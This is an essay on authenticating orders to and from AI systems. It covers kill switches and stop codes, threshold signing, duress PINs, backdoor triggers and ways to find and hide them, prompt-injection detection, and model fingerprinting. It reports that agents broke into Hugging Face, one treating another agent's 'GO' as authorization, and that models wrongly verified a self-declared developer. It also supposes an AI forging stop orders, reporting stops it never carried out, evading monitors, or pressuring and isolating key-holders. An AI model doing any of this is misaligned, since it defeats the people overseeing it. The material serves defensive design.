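Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should assume by default that it isn't talking with Anthropic, which rarely joins a conversation. If a user's message includes unverified text presented as coming from Anthropic or the operator (the business whose product uses Claude), Claude should generally trust that text no more than it trusts the user.

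A request for more caution needs less proof than a request for less caution. In the constitution's example, an operator allows Claude to swear, and Claude then receives an unverified request in the operator's name to stop. Claude can comply without verifying the request, because it would stop swearing if any user asked.

### A test that the model writes and grades

Abbas and Xu studied what happens when a user asks the model itself to verify who they are. They told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 that they had helped develop the models, and asked each one whether it could confirm this from the conversation alone. All four replied that they couldn't. They then asked for ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user, and for a verdict on the answers. They also gave a fifth model, Llama 3.2, a longer version of the test on a Windows computer.

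Their answers combined public information about each model family with detailed engineering explanations. They never supplied an employee record, a password or a signature.

| Model | Response to the request for a test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to write one | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Wrote questions, but treated them as a test of knowledge only | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Wrote and graded a test | Verified |
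| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Wrote and graded a test | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Wrote and graded a test | Accepted the user as its developer |

Mistral's questions were about an undisclosed dataset and private deployment details. It had no record of the right answers, so it could judge only whether the replies sounded like a developer's. A sentry would make the same mistake if he made up a challenge on the spot and accepted any reply that sounded military. Harder questions wouldn't help, because the model would have no record of those answers either.

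The false verdict didn't lead to new privileges in the cases Abbas and Xu probed. Qwen and Mistral replied that developer status brought no hidden mode, relaxed safety rules or extra tool permissions. These self-descriptions are weaker evidence than a refusal of an actual request. Llama did refuse actual requests for server names, internal network addresses and access keys. But it also claimed to see details of its own hardware and settings, and described a cloud system although it was running on the Windows computer.

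The experiment covered only five models, with no reported repeat runs, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often. The same model might have given a different verdict on another run.

The mistake becomes dangerous when other software relies on it. An agent might save "role: developer, status: verified" in its memory, and an access-control program might later treat this as fact. Abbas and Xu recommend storing the issuer, strength and expiry date of each proof of identity in fields that a model's text can never change.

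### Honesty strings and tags

Sometimes the model needs proof that the company is being honest. AI companies routinely test models in invented situations, so if a company offers a model payment for revealing that its goals differ from the company's, the model has good reason to suspect another test. Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, 2025) proposes that the company choose an "honesty string" and promise never to lie to a model when that string is present, except in the text used for the model's initial training.

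Finnveden suggests announcing the string publicly so that future models can learn about it from their training data. A liar who could insert it would be very convincing, so by default the company's software removes it from users' messages before the model receives them, and lets it through only in requests that someone has verified as honest.

If a fraudster copies the string from the announcement and types it above a false promise, the filter deletes the string and the model receives the promise without proof. If the company had kept the string secret and used no filter, a single leak would have let anyone make a lie look official. The model itself could leak the string, because it has to know the string to recognize it.

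Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) sets out a detailed policy for an imaginary company, whose promise of honesty covers only the statement between a pair of tags. The company trains its models on the policy and on internal records of how staff have applied it. It also trains them to reject near copies of the tags, such as versions with different spacing or capitalization.

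Only designated administrators may use the tags. The company filters them out of messages from outside users and input from internal tools. It could also filter out similar strings, or give the tag its own token and block that token. Blocking one token is simpler than anticipating every variation, but the model would still have to learn to ignore look-alikes.

Staff log every authorized use and any unauthorized use they discover. A compliance officer reviews the log each quarter and publishes a report on whether the company followed the policy. Misuse could go unnoticed for up to three months between reviews.

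The draft leaves open whether to publish the tags. Publishing them would give a model more evidence that the policy is real, but would also help anyone who found a way around the filter. In a footnote, Forethought considers a compromise: the company keeps the tag secret but publishes its hash. The model could then hash the tag it received and compare the result with the published hash. But a model can't easily calculate a hash by itself, and if it uses an outside tool, the company could fake the tool's output.

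The filter has limits too. Finnveden acknowledges that some employees may have enough access to get around it. A company also can't filter what people type into copies of a model they run on their own computers. A filter also doesn't stop someone from persuading a model that a different string is the real one, so both proposals rely on training the model to resist that. Llama's acceptance of an invented developer suggests that such training would need thorough testing.

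### Whether a model can check a signature unaided

A digital signature would require the model to know only the public key, but Finnveden knew of no way for a language model to check one in a forward pass, the single run of calculations that produces its next token. He thought the model would have to use a tool. Whoever controlled the tool could make it approve a false signature, so protecting the tool would be about as hard as protecting the filter.

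*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives this doubt some support. A backdoor is a hidden condition that makes a model behave as its attacker chose. The paper covers backdoors that an attacker installs by training a model on examples labeled as either triggers or ordinary text.

Kaneko's proof starts from the fact that when training installs a check in a model, the training procedure has learned that check from examples. Anyone else with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and get a working copy. If the copy is impossible to learn in a reasonable time, the attacker can't install the original this way either. A secret key doesn't get around this. If the key is in the model's input, anyone inspecting the input can read it, and if the model learned the key from examples, the same argument applies.

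Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two checks of the same form. When the key was one secret position in the text, the attacker's success rose with the quality of the copy. When the key was random and recovering it was a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the copy did better than chance.

The proof doesn't cover a check that a developer writes directly into a model's weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024 with a cryptographic backdoor. Finnveden's doubt is therefore well founded for ordinary training on examples, but not for every way of building a model. A company could try to write a signature check into the weights openly, since the public key doesn't need to be secret.

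A model that reasons in writing could also attempt the calculation step by step. Checking one common kind of signature takes roughly 3,000 multiplications of 77-digit numbers. If the model made a mistake in only 1 multiplication in 10,000, about a quarter of its checks would go wrong. An ordinary program can do the same calculation correctly in less than a millisecond.

### Trigger phrases in the weights

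A simpler plan is to train the model to stop whenever it receives a secret trigger phrase. Some developers already use trained phrases to protect models, for example as fingerprints that identify stolen copies. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that people should assume such protections are insecure unless rigorous, standardized tests show otherwise. Research on finding malicious triggers supports their caution, because a thief could use the same methods to find a company's stop phrase.

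*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The method needs the original model, from before the trigger was trained in, and at least five harmless versions trained from that original.

1. It subtracts the original weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what the extra training changed.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. Call this measurement σ.
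3. It makes the same measurement between pairs of harmless versions and finds the token's mean, μ, and standard deviation, *s*.
4. It calculates (σ − μ)/*s* for each token and picks the one with the highest score, ignoring punctuation and short fragments.

The comparison with harmless versions is essential because any extra training affects many of the same tokens. Two unrelated harmless versions had a correlation of 0.78 before this correction.

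In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Across 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of model, its top choice was part of the trigger every time. If a thief learned "lantern" this way and the other word, "copper", was also a single token, he would have fewer than 100,000 two-token phrases left to try, counting both orders. Trying them all at ten a second on his own copy of the model would take less than three hours.

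A company could hide its phrase from this method. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty for high trigger scores, and the method failed on all of them, though their backdoors still worked perfectly. But the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines, so a better way of combining the results might find it. The main tests used models with fewer than half a billion parameters, and Khilar makes no claim about much larger ones.

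Other methods run the suspect model. Khilar cites one that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which extracts memorized training examples from a model and searches them for recurring strings. On a task involving insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. The largest model in the scanner's evaluation had 14 billion parameters.

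A thief may not need the exact phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also set off the trained behavior. If a stop phrase worked the same way, ordinary text might stop the system by accident. Someone who knew the phrase could stop it on purpose by putting the phrase on a web page the agent was likely to read.

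### A gate outside the model

A gate is an ordinary program that controls what the model can do. The engineer enters her code in the gate instead of the chat. The gate checks the code and acts without involving the model, for example by cutting off the model's network access. The model never receives the code, so it can't repeat it. A user who convinces the model that he is its developer gains nothing, because the model doesn't make the decision.

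The gate can count wrong guesses from everyone, which the model can't do. If the gate allows ten tries in total at a random six-digit code, a guesser has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. But an attacker could enter ten wrong codes to lock the engineer out just when she needs to stop the system.

A signing device unlocked by a memorized PIN avoids this problem because the engineer enters the PIN on the device, not at the gate. Only someone holding the device can use up the PIN attempts, so a remote attacker can't lock her out by guessing.

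The device signs the text of each order together with a fresh challenge from the gate, and the gate checks the signature with her public key. The model can safely read the signed order, because the gate will reject it if the model sends it again or changes "pause for one hour" to "pause for one minute".

### The Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) presents a detailed design for such a gate: a separate program that keeps keys in protected hardware and signs requests for the agent. AI coding agents often use passwords and access tokens that any program on the same computer can read. In a 2025 attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and used AI tools installed there to help search for them.

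Suppose the engineer wants an agent to edit one collection of code but to ask her before publishing anything.

1. The authenticator creates a key for that one service. It shows the engineer in plain language what the agent may do and when the permission expires. She signs this "mandate" with a passkey, a private key that she can unlock on her phone with a PIN.
2. When the agent asks to save an edit, the authenticator checks the mandate. It then signs the request along with a fresh challenge from the service and a counter that rises with each use.
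3. When the agent asks to publish, the authenticator sends a summary of that exact action to her phone. Her approval covers only that action, so the agent can't reuse it for another.
4. The service checks the signatures, challenge, counter and mandate before it gives the agent short-lived access. If the counter hasn't risen, someone may have copied the key, and the service cancels it.

The agent can't choose which service a signature is for, because the software that runs the agent takes the address from the live connection, much as a web browser does for a person using a passkey. If hidden text on a web page sends the agent to a fake login site, the authenticator has no key for that site. But if the text tells the agent to ruin code that it has permission to edit, the authenticator will sign the request, and the mandate will only limit the damage.

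Ganesan hasn't yet built a full version of the design, but judges from incident reports, not tests, that it would have blocked three of five real attacks and contained the other two.

The engineer's attention is another weak point. If she carelessly approves 1 harmful request in 20, an agent that makes 14 such requests has about an even chance of getting at least one through. Someone could also force her to approve a request, and the service would accept it unless her phone had a duress signal.

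Even when a person approves an action carefully, the action carried out may be different. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argue that identity, authorization and execution each need separate evidence. Suppose the engineer approves a restart of "server 2", and someone gives that name to a different machine before the agent acts. The wrong machine restarts, even though her signature is genuine and the gate checked it correctly.

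The paper's proposed proof would tie an agent to one exact request, the circumstances in which it made the request, and a particular version of the rules. The prototype leaves out the circumstances, and the paper describes the link between an approved request and the action actually carried out as an open problem.

### If the AI can change the gate

Ganesan's design assumes that the attacker has no administrator rights on the computer. An agent with those rights over a gate could replace the engineer's public key with its own and sign orders that the gate would accept, without learning her code. It could also delete the check, reset the count of wrong guesses, or keep working while reporting that it had carried out a stop order. A 56-bit code would protect against these changes no better than a four-digit PIN.

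Protected hardware stops an agent from copying a key, but Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. An attacker with administrator rights could therefore get the hardware to sign unauthorized requests.

The authenticator also keeps a log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, and it sends the latest hash to every service it contacts. An administrator can shut the authenticator down, but this leaves a gap that others can detect. The log helps people discover interference afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

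A gate also can't stop actions that don't pass through it. An agent needs a signature to publish code on an outside service, but not to edit files on its own computer. If the engineer canceled all of the agent's keys, it would lose access to outside services but could still change local files. To stop it completely, she would need control over the computer itself.

The design's best protection is that the outside service, not the agent's machine, checks approvals. The service verifies the signature from the engineer's phone, so an agent that rewrites the authenticator on its own machine still can't forge her permission to publish. This works only while the agent has no control over the service. A company whose agents maintain its access-control software would have to keep the list of valid public keys on a machine that those agents can't change.

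## Human-held codes for stopping an AI system or releasing its limits

A gate that checks signatures also needs a rule about whose signatures count. One engineer might be enough to pause an AI system, while giving it internet access might require several people to agree. Companies and governments have begun to decide who may order a shutdown, but have paid less attention to how to verify that the order is genuine.

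### Emergency controls at AI companies

No single button can turn off a powerful AI system, because it runs on many computers at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how companies instead use software to watch for dangerous behavior and cut off what an agent needs. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the agent's credentials.

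OpenAI changed its procedure after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), monitoring software now reads the models' written reasoning and pages researchers and security engineers when it detects dangerous actions. For the most severe alerts, the company expects these staff to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. SOE's Dutch section, by contrast, kept sending agents to the Netherlands while its doubts were unresolved.

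A responder who declares an alert false lets the activity continue, so an attacker has a reason to persuade or threaten whoever is on duty. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. This would remove the half-hour wait and the responder an attacker could pressure, but that responder might also have recognized a false alarm.

OpenAI told two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's August report, not from Reuters' account of the letter. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the letter to September 2, but Casar (2026), replying on September 2, dates it to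 August 31. He called the letter insufficient and said it left questions unanswered, including whether someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests.

All these controls, including stop codes, depend on someone noticing a problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten trials, and there were only eight that it caught every time.

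### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, to require shutdown controls. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, because no law was designed for the purpose.

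The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would apply to an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely.

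The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their consent. Covered incidents include:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
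- a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day.

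The bill requires the department to verify, through audits or inspections, that a company has obeyed an order, but it has no rule for verifying that the order is real. Suppose someone with the Secretary's cloned voice phones the night manager of an AI company, demands an immediate shutdown and mentions the $20 million. The manager has a strong reason to obey, and the bill gives her no countersign to ask for and no public key to check. The department could fill this gap in its regulations, or in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days. The bill's only procedures for lifting an order are reconsideration and court review.

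In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. His office presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach, but that breach might not have counted as a covered incident. The bill excludes structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, and the breach began in a test with an unreleased model.

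### Shutdown orders in Britain and the EU

A British proposal deals more directly with how a shutdown order reaches an operator. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would allow regulations that empower a minister to shut down data centers, or the AI systems they run, in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Data center operators would have to provide secure channels for the minister's orders and hold regular exercises to make sure they could receive an order safely and carry it out. Before restarting, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

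The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by June 3. A version by Lord Clement-Jones, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extends the same duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a large scale. Failure to meet them could bring up to two years in prison.

The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September. It argued that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). A week earlier, Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) had reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threatened national security. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes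 the government's own, more modest amendment of October 19 as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats.

The Next Web reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market. Removing a model from the market is slower and more public than an emergency stop, so the provider has more time to confirm that the demand is genuine.

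### Why stop and release orders need different proof

A false stop order interrupts a service that the company can usually restart, but a false release order may cause harm that nobody can undo. For example, if a system uses newly granted internet access to copy its weights to someone else's computers, revoking the access won't delete the copy.

We can work out how much proof each order needs. Suppose an order has a chance *p* of being genuine. Let *A* be the cost of obeying a false order and *B* the cost of ignoring a genuine one. Obeying is the better choice when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, which means when

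*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

The table uses invented costs.

| Order | Cost of obeying a false order | Cost of ignoring a genuine order | Obey if the chance that it is genuine exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | $1 million in lost service | $100 million in harm | 1% |
| Release | $100 million in harm | $1 million in delay | 99% |

Given these consequences, the gate should accept a stop order even if it is doubtful and reject a release order even if it is probably genuine. Claude's constitution similarly sets a lower standard of proof for requests to be more cautious than for requests to be less cautious.

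The harms depend on what the system does. If it balances a power grid, a sudden stop could cut off power to hospitals, and *A* is no longer small. Under the US bill, the Secretary must consider such disruption and whether to require companies to be able to move critical work to a backup or an earlier version. For such a system, the engineer's stop order should start the backup before it shuts anything down.

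The wording of an order can also hide whether it stops an AI system or releases a limit on it. "Stop the monitor" sounds like a stop order, but it removes a limit on the system that the monitor watches. Restarting a paused system is also a release, as is dismissing an alert about it. The gate should therefore classify each order by its effect on what the AI can do.

An AI agent may accept very little proof that it has been released from a limit. According to OpenAI's report, during the July breach one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, with no authority over it, wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, but a gate that requires a signature would not depend on that training. Speed also matters,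 because the six-minute deadline was much shorter than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for checking an alert.

### The case against easy stops

If stopping a system takes little proof, anyone who wants to interrupt its work can do so easily. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, supports the US bill in principle, but warns in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that criminals might try to take over an AI company's shutdown switch, forge an order to use it, or demand a ransom for giving it back. He also asks who would decide, how fast, and what would happen if a false alarm shut down something critical.

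His company sells AI security, so he has an interest in stressing the danger, but the arithmetic supports him. If 200 employees at a company can each stop a system, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of doing so by mistake or out of malice, the chance of at least one false stop is 18% per year. An outside attacker could also use a stolen code repeatedly until the company noticed the theft and replaced the code.

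Frequent false stops could make the company less safe as well as less productive. Staff who had lost several days' work might add approvals to the stop procedure or learn to ignore it. Strategic Air Command gave up secret unlock codes because it feared they would delay a launch, and a company under commercial pressure might give up an easy stop because it halted work too readily.

One way to limit sabotage by a single holder is to let any holder pause a system for an hour but require a second holder to extend the pause. But an AI system that could keep the other holders from answering their phones could wait out the hour. It's safer for a pause to last until several holders agree to end it, although a saboteur could then cause a longer outage.

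A stop order also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Marlin notes that an agent may have found security flaws, written tools to exploit them and gained access to another network before anyone stops it. The switch has to cut off that access as well as stop the model.

### Splitting a secret among five people

A threshold scheme splits a secret among *n* people so that any *k* of them, but no fewer, can use it. Giving one word of the phrase "copper lantern" to an engineer and the other to her deputy doesn't achieve this, because each of them then knows half the phrase, and the phrase can't be used if either is away.

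The usual method hides the secret in a curve. Three points determine a parabola, so a scheme that needs three holders uses a parabola. Suppose the secret is 4. A computer picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve 4 + 3*x* + 2*x*². It substitutes each holder's number for *x*, divides the result by 11 and gives the holder the remainder as a share.

| Holder (*x*) | Value of the curve | Share |
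|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 18 | 7 |
| 3 | 31 | 9 |
| 4 | 48 | 4 |
| 5 | 69 | 3 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third. This gives 27 − 21 + 9 = 15, and the secret is 4, the remainder after dividing by 11. Holders 1 and 2 can work out only that the secret is 6 plus the third share, minus 11 if the sum is more than 10. The third share could be any number from 0 to 10, so the secret could be too, and they learn nothing about it from their two shares. A real scheme replaces 11 with a prime number dozens of digits long.

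If the three holders combine their shares on a computer, that computer has the whole secret. An AI system that controlled the computer could keep a copy and never need the holders again. The gate can avoid this by requiring three signatures on the same order, each from a different holder's signing device.

Requiring more holders makes misuse harder, but also makes it more likely that too few will be available. Suppose each of five holders has a 90% chance of being reachable when the company needs an order signed, and an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each one, for example by bribery or threats. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least three are reachable is

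10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five holders can be reached. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives the chance that the attacker compromises at least three.

| Signatures needed | Chance that enough holders are reachable | Chance that an attacker compromises enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
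| 3 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three or four signatures for a release order is reasonable because the company can usually wait for a missing holder. Letting any one holder order an urgent stop gives the best chance of success, but the 41% risk of misuse is too high if each false stop is expensive. The company could let one holder order a brief pause and require two for a full shutdown.

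### When one AI can approach every holder

Requiring three of the five holders to sign keeps the risk of misuse low only if an attacker has to succeed separately with each one. An AI system might be able to reuse an argument that worked on one holder to persuade the others. If the holders consult each other before signing, the first one it persuades may help persuade the rest. They may also use the same email system or model of signing device, so a single flaw could expose all of them.

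Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI finds an approach that works on everyone. If it doesn't, it has an independent 5.3% chance of succeeding with each holder, so each holder's overall risk is still 10%. The chance that it gets three signatures is now 5.1%, about six times as high as before. Requiring all five signatures would still leave a risk of slightly more than 5%, because an approach that works on everyone would get all five.

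Code holders can become unreachable in the same way. An AI system that runs the company's phones and calendars could keep several of them from hearing about an emergency, and so could an accidental power cut.

If all five code holders work in the same office, replacing one with someone from another organization, who uses different equipment and doesn't rely on the company's AI for information, would help more than adding a sixth from that office. Each holder should also check the reason for an order separately. A two-person rule prevents a launch officer from acting alone, but both officers will still act on the same mistaken message.

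### Permission that lapses unless someone renews it

A stop code works only if someone can send it and the system receives it. The opposite arrangement is a permission that expires after a set time. For example, a gate might let an AI system run until noon tomorrow, then shut it down unless three of the five holders have signed a renewal.

An AI system can defeat a stop code just by blocking a message or keeping the holders from noticing a problem, but it needs valid signatures to defeat an expiring permission. A frightened holder can also help stop the system by doing nothing, which is easier than sending a code. However, a system with nothing wrong also stops whenever too few holders respond. With the 99.1% availability in the table, daily renewal would fail about three times a year. Weekly renewal would fail about once every two years, but a dangerous system could run for up to a week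 before its permission ran out.

Starting to collect signatures a day early would prevent many accidental stops. Keeping the signers attentive is harder. People who sign a renewal every morning may stop checking what they sign, or may write a program to sign for them, and the permission then continues even if no one is paying attention. Announced tests, in which the holders must refuse a renewal because of a fault planted in the day's report, would show whether they still read it.

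A company that uses both methods can let one holder stop the system early, and rely on the permission to lapse if nobody can act. But neither method works on a copy moved to computers that the company's gate doesn't control. A stop phrase trained into the model would still be in the copy, though whoever ran it could filter the phrase out of the input or retrain the model to ignore it.

Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, for AI chips that run only with a valid "operating license". Because the chip would check the license, even a stolen model would stop if it ran on such a chip and the license lapsed. Versions of the technology exist, but the institute says engineers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attacks. Countries would also have to coordinate so that every advanced chip had the mechanism, because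 a thief could otherwise use chips without it.

A chip also needs a reliable way to tell when a license has run out. If it relies on the computer's clock, an attacker with administrator rights can turn the clock back. The license could instead allow a fixed number of calculations, which the chip counts in protected memory. Whoever holds the key that signs the licenses can stop every chip that depends on it, so this key would need stronger protection than any single company's stop code.

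### A duress code for a key-holder

An attacker could force the engineer to sign a release order. Her signature would still be valid, so the gate needs another way to detect the coercion. The following design combines a second PIN with a delay.

1. The engineer uses dice to choose two unrelated six-digit PINs for her signing device, one for normal use and one for duress. She sets them up in person, with no AI system present.
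2. Either PIN produces a valid signature. The device also attaches a short encrypted note to every order, recording which PIN she used. Each note has the same length and includes fresh random digits, so normal and duress notes look alike. Only a small monitoring team outside the company can decrypt them.
3. After any release order, the gate displays the same message, that the order will take effect in four hours. It waits for a signed approval from the monitoring team before it releases anything.
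4. If a note signals duress, the team withholds its approval and sends help to find the engineer. It doesn't mention the signal in any reply to her, as London did to its captured operators.

The AI system can know all of this and still be unable to tell the notes apart. This is an advantage over a code phrase about Thursday's lunch, which stops working once a model reads about it. The monitoring team also needs phones and records that the AI can't reach, or the AI may learn from the team's response which kind of note was sent.

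The duress signal should also freeze release orders from the other four holders, because the attacker may be threatening them too. It shouldn't shut down the AI system immediately, because the attacker would realize what the engineer had done while he was still standing beside her. If he forces her to sign a stop order, the system should stop as usual, and the signal should warn the other holders to investigate before they restart it.

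After four hours the attacker will notice that nothing has changed. Holding one genuine order in ten for extra review would do little to disguise this. If the attacker already thinks there is an even chance that the engineer used her duress PIN, a delay should raise his estimate to 91%. The team therefore has to reach her before the four hours are over. If the attacker is the AI system itself, pretending to grant the release wouldn't work for long, since the system can test whether it has internet access.

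As with an office alarm, an attacker who makes a holder write down both her PINs and picks one at random has an even chance of avoiding the duress signal. If the release needs three signatures and he must do this to three holders, his chance of avoiding all three duress PINs is 1 in 8.

False alarms should be manageable because release orders are rare. If a company issues 1,000 a year with three signatures each, and 1 PIN entry in 10,000 is a duress PIN typed by mistake, the team will investigate a false alarm about once every three years. Holders would need to practice the duress PIN far more often than that to remember it. During drills, the team can treat the signal as real until it has seen the holder in person, since a real attack might happen on the same day.

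### The backdoor objection

A code that makes an AI system obey also gives power to the people who hold it. Suppose a company trains its model to drop every restriction for anyone who types a secret phrase, and only three executives know the phrase. They could have the model spy on rivals or help them seize control of a government, while everyone else believed that the ordinary restrictions applied. In the past, people who planned such things needed many others to carry them out, and some of those others could refuse or report the plan. A model that did the work and obeyed the phrase would remove that obstacle.

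A secret phrase would let executives with no technical skill make a model obey them. It would work at once and might leave no trace except a line in a chat log that they could delete. Supporters of emergency codes can reply that employees who control a model's weights could retrain it to obey them anyway, but only a few engineers could do that.

Restricting the code to stop orders is better, because a stop-only code can't make the model do anything new. Insiders could still use it to stop a system that was detecting their own fraud, or to shut down an AI service that a rival depended on just before an important decision.

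The company could also publish the list of possible orders, the number of signatures each one needs and the public keys of the people who may sign. Only the holders' PINs and private keys would stay secret. An outside organization could log every order, so that the holders couldn't use their power in secret. However, publishing one mechanism doesn't prove that the company hasn't hidden another in the model's weights, and methods for finding hidden triggers can miss them.

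The choice of key holders matters as much as their number. Suppose two of the five holders are executives who have agreed to misuse a release order, and the other three are outsiders, each of whom they have a 10% chance of winning over. If the gate needs three signatures, the executives need only one outsider, and their chance of success is 27%. If it needs four, they need two outsiders, and their chance falls to 2.8%. The higher threshold slows genuine releases, but the delay is reasonable because it helps keep two colleagues from acting almost alone.

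These replies don't justify a secret phrase that expands a model's powers, because its holders can use it without anyone else's agreement or knowledge. They are a much better defense of signed orders that pass through a public gate.

Governments can misuse a stop power as well. Under the US bill, one cabinet member could keep a company's system shut down while the company appealed. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report explaining the order, but the bill sets no deadline. Sobel's amendment would require a report to Parliament within seven days and reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both Houses.

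## Secret challenges for verifying an AI system

An engineer who proves her identity to an AI system may also want the system to prove its identity to her. For example, if her company rents access to a model through a reseller, she may want to check that the reseller is providing the model the company pays for. She could ask the system a question that only the genuine model should be able to answer.

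### Four things she might want to know

| Question | What a secret can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the expected weights? | A model trained on the secret produced the answer | Copies and retrained versions give the same answer |
| Does the expected operator run them? | Someone with the operator's private key signed the answer | The operator may have used different weights |
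| Has someone hijacked this session? | The model still follows a test instruction | A hijacked model may follow it too |
| Are the model's aims unchanged? | Nothing | Everything that matters |

Otsuka and colleagues similarly distinguish between a trained model, a configured agent, a running process and the authority someone has delegated to it. In their scheme, two services that use the same weights have the same model identity even if their instructions make them behave differently. Any copy of the weights also contains the secret, so the operator needs a separate private key.

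Hijacking often starts with hostile instructions in a document that an agent reads. *DataSentinel* (2025) describes a check for such documents. The system instructs a separate detector model to repeat a random key, such as seven characters, and ignore the document that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, the system treats the document as contaminated. The check covers incoming documents, so the engineer couldn't use it to find out whether someone has already taken over her session. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) also shows that a hijacked detector can still return the key.

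A correct answer to a secret challenge can't show that a model's aims are unchanged, because the model can remember the answer whatever its aims are. A soldier who has decided to change sides still knows that the reply to "Rainbow" is "Archer". A model with new aims might also have a reason to answer correctly, since a wrong answer would draw attention. Engineers can learn more by watching what the model does in situations it doesn't expect. Secrecy helps keep those tests unpredictable, but they only sample the model's behavior, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently.

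### How developers fingerprint a model

A model fingerprint is a set of secret question-and-answer pairs that a developer trains into a model. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes how one was created and used.

1. A language model writes thousands of short English prompts that look like ordinary requests.
2. For each prompt, the developer ranks the tokens that the original model might produce next. She skips the likeliest ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random.
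3. She trains the model on these pairs. To protect its general abilities, she mixes in text from the original model and keeps pulling the weights back toward their original values.
4. Later, she sends some of the prompts to a suspect model and counts the expected answers.

For example, the most likely ways to finish "For a rainy weekend, remember to pack" might be "an umbrella" or "a raincoat". The secret answer might begin with "books", which is sensible but less common.

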